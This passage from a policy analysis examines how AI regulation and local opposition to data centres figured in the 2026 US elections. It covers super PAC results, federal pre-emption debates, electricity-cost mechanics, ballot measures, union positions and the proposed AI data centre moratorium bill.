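Public First also backed three other Democrats who won, in Ohio, Pennsylvania and San Francisco, and two Republicans who lost in Texas. The San Francisco winner was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

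### Whether AI decided the results

Party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats won all ten of the general elections in which they faced Republicans, whichever network had helped them. That count excludes San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. In Florida, a Democrat helped by Leading the Future beat a Republican helped by Public First. Ricketts, the only Republican who won, faced an independent. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so many of these candidates would probably have won without help from either network.

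The New York primary is a better test in one respect, because all the candidates were Democrats. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent heavily against him. The industry's supporters helped to defeat him, though he might have lost anyway. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and was not clearly more favourable to the industry.

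Some of the advertising did not explicitly mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement that a Leading the Future committee ran for Chris Gober, a Republican in a Texas primary. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment to "defeat China". He won the nomination, but viewers of the advertisement are very unlikely to have based their votes on pre-emption.

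Win rates are not much use either, because both networks can raise theirs by backing candidates who are sure to win. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and notes that most races where AI and cryptocurrency groups spent money were in safe seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

AI may still have mattered to voters. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named other issues, including the cost of living and government corruption. Because respondents could name more than one factor, some may have included AI even though it didn't change their vote. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in voters' priorities, though it had risen faster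 than any other.

### No agreed federal law

The groups that blocked the moratorium have not agreed on a federal law to replace the state ones. Blackburn wanted laws on children's safety and privacy before any pre-emption. Public First Action is open to pre-emption with adequate safeguards. According to a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, even Public First and Leading the Future partly agree on a national standard, and both want to protect children online.

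A federal law that set only a minimum would let states go further, and nearly everyone who opposed the moratorium could support it. But companies would still face different rules in different states, and avoiding that is the main argument for a national standard. A law that set a limit would give companies the single rulebook they want, but the moratorium's opponents would have to decide which state laws they were willing to lose. Trade unions and nationalists would have had the same difficulty writing a replacement for NAFTA.

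A limit could also split the opponents if it came with separate deals for different groups. Performers might accept pre-emption if it came with a federal law on digital copies, and child-safety groups might accept it with the Kids Online Safety Act. AI safety groups could get mandatory testing, and unions might be satisfied if the law left workplace rules alone. State officials who object to losing their authority would be harder to win over, because better federal rules wouldn't restore it.

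AI-industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors have already funded a super PAC together, Guardrails Alliance. Gage reports that it opposed five candidates in the general election, including one Democrat, and that all five lost. However, the donors had to agree only on which candidates to defeat and didn't need to agree on what a law should contain.

As of December 2026, there is no comprehensive federal AI law, and states continue to write their own. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue under the new Democratic Congress but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto the Democrats' planned bills and wants state laws overridden, so a deal would probably have to combine some testing with some pre-emption. The groups that were allied in 2025 would each have to decide whether such a deal gave them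 enough.

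## Local opposition to data centres

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, give people a financial reason to resist AI that has nothing to do with their jobs. They use so much electricity that they can raise other customers' bills. Neighbours also object to their noise, water use and land use, which are personal harms but not financial ones unless they lower house values. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on dozens of local measures about data centres, and restrictions won almost everywhere. If those voters cared only about their bills and neighbourhoods, companies could satisfy them without changing anything about AI.

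### How a data centre can raise other people's bills

A data centre can raise or lower electricity bills, depending on what new grid equipment it needs and how much of the cost it pays. Utilities recover the cost of new power lines and substations through the rates they charge. Suppose a utility's grid costs $100 million a year and it sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and serving it adds $40 million a year to the cost of the grid, the average charge rises to 11.2 cents. If serving it adds only $10 million, the charge falls to 8.8 cents, because the utility can spread its costs over more sales.

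The other way is through capacity prices, which some grid operators pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia, sets this price by auction. Every plant it selects gets the same price, set by the most expensive plant it needs, so when spare plants are scarce, a little extra demand can make capacity much more expensive for everyone.

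PJM's independent market monitor estimated that the capacity auction for the year starting in June 2025, which cost $14.7 billion, would have cost $9.3 billion (63%) less without existing and expected data centres. The price was about $270 a day per megawatt, up from $29 the year before. At that price, a household that needs three kilowatts at peak times would pay about $296 a year (0.003 × 270 × 365). If data centres account for 63% of that too, they cost the household nearly $190 a year. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because part of the $9.3 billion pays for capacity that data centres themselves use.

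### Two fights in Ohio

In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Alex Lundry (2026) reports that about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer.

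In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people, Meta plans a $1 billion data centre that could draw up to 1.4 gigawatts. Residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Piqua also banned data centres outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A new ban doesn't necessarily stop a project that a city has already approved, so Meta's may still go ahead.

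The opposition in Ohio crossed party lines. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots group, supported restrictions in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. In an October poll that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on building data centres. In a national exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed having a data centre in their own community.

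Trapnell lists voters' worries as electricity and water demand, land, noise and pressure on local grids. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) also points to anger over utility costs and pollution. Neither list includes jobs lost to AI.

Some people also resented having no say. In a national survey that Lundry describes, 28% of voters said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a remark by Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns. He said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

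### How much of the opposition is about AI

Lundry thinks the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it that people could vote against. When the survey asked what worried people about data centres, higher electricity bills came first, but only 23% chose them, compared with 15% for AI harms, 15% for strain on the grid and 13% for water use. OpenAI paid for the survey, and would presumably prefer it to show concern about electricity bills rather than AI.

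In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry also cites, 40% supported building data centres nationally and 40% opposed it, but 52% opposed building them in New Jersey and 65% opposed building them in their own town. So as many as 40% may object to data centres in general, and at least another 25% object mainly to having one nearby.

Electricity bills can't easily explain that extra local opposition. New Jersey and Virginia are both in the PJM electricity market, so a data centre in Virginia can raise New Jersey's capacity prices too. Voters may not know this, or they may be thinking of noise, water use and land use, which affect people living near the site.

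In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, as mentioned earlier, fewer voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative came with AI rules:

| Alternative to a ban | Ban data centres | Allow them | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| AI rules on safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protection | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The wording of the ban was the same both times. None of the rules would reduce a data centre's noise or its use of power and water, so someone who cared only about those things should have chosen the ban in both cases. The 19-point fall therefore suggests that many people's opposition depends partly on how AI itself is governed.

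This survey result doesn't show that respondents were thinking of the country as a whole. The rules included job protections such as retraining, which could appeal to people afraid for their own jobs. Some respondents may have assumed that a data centre with "guardrails" would be better for the local area in every way. The question also mentioned AI rules, which people might not have considered if a developer had simply applied to build nearby.

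Some of the remaining 38% may have been worried about bills or noise, but others may have wanted to stop AI altogether or doubted that companies would obey the rules. A survey could separate these groups by randomly varying whether a proposed data centre comes with AI rules, a guarantee on bills, both or neither.

The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures seem to come from a third question, which offered data centres with or without guardrails but didn't offer a ban. People who wanted no data centre had to pick one of those two options or say they weren't sure.

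### The unions that want the work

Construction workers have a financial reason to support data centres. Fortune (2026) cites union officials who say that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in central Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in the Washington, D.C., area. An occupational exposure score would miss this interest because it doesn't include the work AI companies create for electricians.

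The unions have used their influence to protect this work. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* reports that union opposition helped defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Virginia, the state building trades council resisted efforts to cut the industry's tax incentives.

Building trades unions support some regulation of data centres. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation whose unions represent more than 3 million workers, backed a Senate bill on data centres that included protections for the people who build them (NABTU, 2026). Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* reports that building trades unions and businesses formed a coalition in October for what they call "common-sense" regulation.

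Other unions want to pause data centre construction. About half a dozen leaders of AFL-CIO unions stood with Senator Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a national pause, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) also supports a pause and rejects what it calls a "false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology".

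The split largely follows members' interests. Professors don't build data centres, so they would lose no work from a pause, and it might slow a technology that could replace some of their teaching. But the AAUP also raises concerns about democratic control and the environment, and its members may well be sincere about them. *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a similar disagreement, with some unions wanting more projects and others wanting a moratorium.

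### Pausing construction

Proposals to pause data centre construction can aim to protect residents or to slow AI. A pause meant to protect residents can end once there are rules on power, water and noise, and it doesn't matter if the company builds abroad instead. A pause meant to slow AI achieves little if it only moves construction elsewhere.

New York's pause on data centre permits is mostly about local effects. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt to new permits for very large data centres until the state had written rules for them. *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium* (Thibault, 2026) describes it as the first statewide moratorium in the country. Matthew Aracich, who leads the building trades council on Long Island, objected that the state already had safeguards and that the pause put the area at a disadvantage (Aracich, 2026, *Debate data centers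 on facts, not moratoriums*).

Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, combines both aims. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws to meet several conditions:

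- The federal government must approve AI products before release, to make sure they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies must prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates.
- New data centres must not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies.
- Affected communities must be able to reject a data centre.
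- Data centres must create union jobs with good wages and apprenticeships.

The first condition is a very strong form of AI safety regulation, while the third and fourth address local complaints. The last condition offers the building trades better jobs, but only after a pause of unknown length, and an electrician may value a job this month more.

The rest of the bill is mainly about AI. Its findings are mostly warnings about AI from executives and scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Only one finding, about a planned data centre in Louisiana, mentions electricity use. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. That ban would make it harder for companies to escape the pause by building abroad, but it isn't needed to keep electricity bills down in Ohio.

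In February, Sanders said that local officials were right about land, water and electricity costs, but that these were not the only concerns (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). When he and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, more than 100 communities had already passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering them, according to his office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS News, 2026).

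### What the November elections changed

Lundry counted 47 local measures in ten states and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46, with a median of about 77% of the vote. Trapnell reports 40 of 41, apparently from a narrower count. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects in a measure whose wording didn't mention data centres.

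Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, reports that the incoming Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas all promised moratoriums on data centre construction. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa's moratorium would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to Stanciuc. None of those conditions concerns what AI models can do, so the pause could end without any progress on AI safety.

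Georgia's result may matter more for electricity bills. Democrats won control of the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996. The commission can influence how utilities divide the cost of new lines and power plants between data centres and households. Democrats had gained their first two seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centres on bills was a major issue.

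These victories don't show that data centres decided many people's votes for governor or Congress. In an experiment, the survey OpenAI paid for asked half the respondents how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. 3% of voters named data centres as their most important issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

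### Whether a deal would satisfy opponents

In the NAFTA debate, growers had no need to defeat the whole agreement once the government protected their crops. AI companies could try something similar by paying the full cost of their power or by building in another place. Whether that would work depends on why people object:

| Main objection | If companies pay the full cost of power | If they build elsewhere |
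|---|---|---|
| Higher bills | Satisfied | Satisfied if the new site doesn't affect prices in the same power market |
| Noise, water or land | Still opposed | Satisfied |
| Severe harm from AI | Still opposed | Still opposed |
| Job losses from AI | Still opposed | Still opposed |

A data centre in PJM can pay for its own power lines, buy its own capacity at the auction price, and still make capacity more expensive for everyone else. To cover its full cost, it would have to bring enough new supply to meet its demand or compensate other customers for the higher price. Residents would also have to trust regulators to enforce the deal.

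Wilmington residents voted against the rezonings even after the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. This is weak evidence that opponents stay engaged after they get what they want, because the land would have remained open to another developer. Voting also took little effort for people already at the polls, while keeping up a campaign for AI safety regulation would take much more.

Even if each local group gives up once a company leaves its town, the company has to find another town and may face a new group there. Enough refusals could slow AI by delaying data centres or making them more expensive, even if no resident intends it. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of planned American capacity. But companies could avoid much of this opposition by building data centres with their own power plants in remote areas, or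 by moving abroad.
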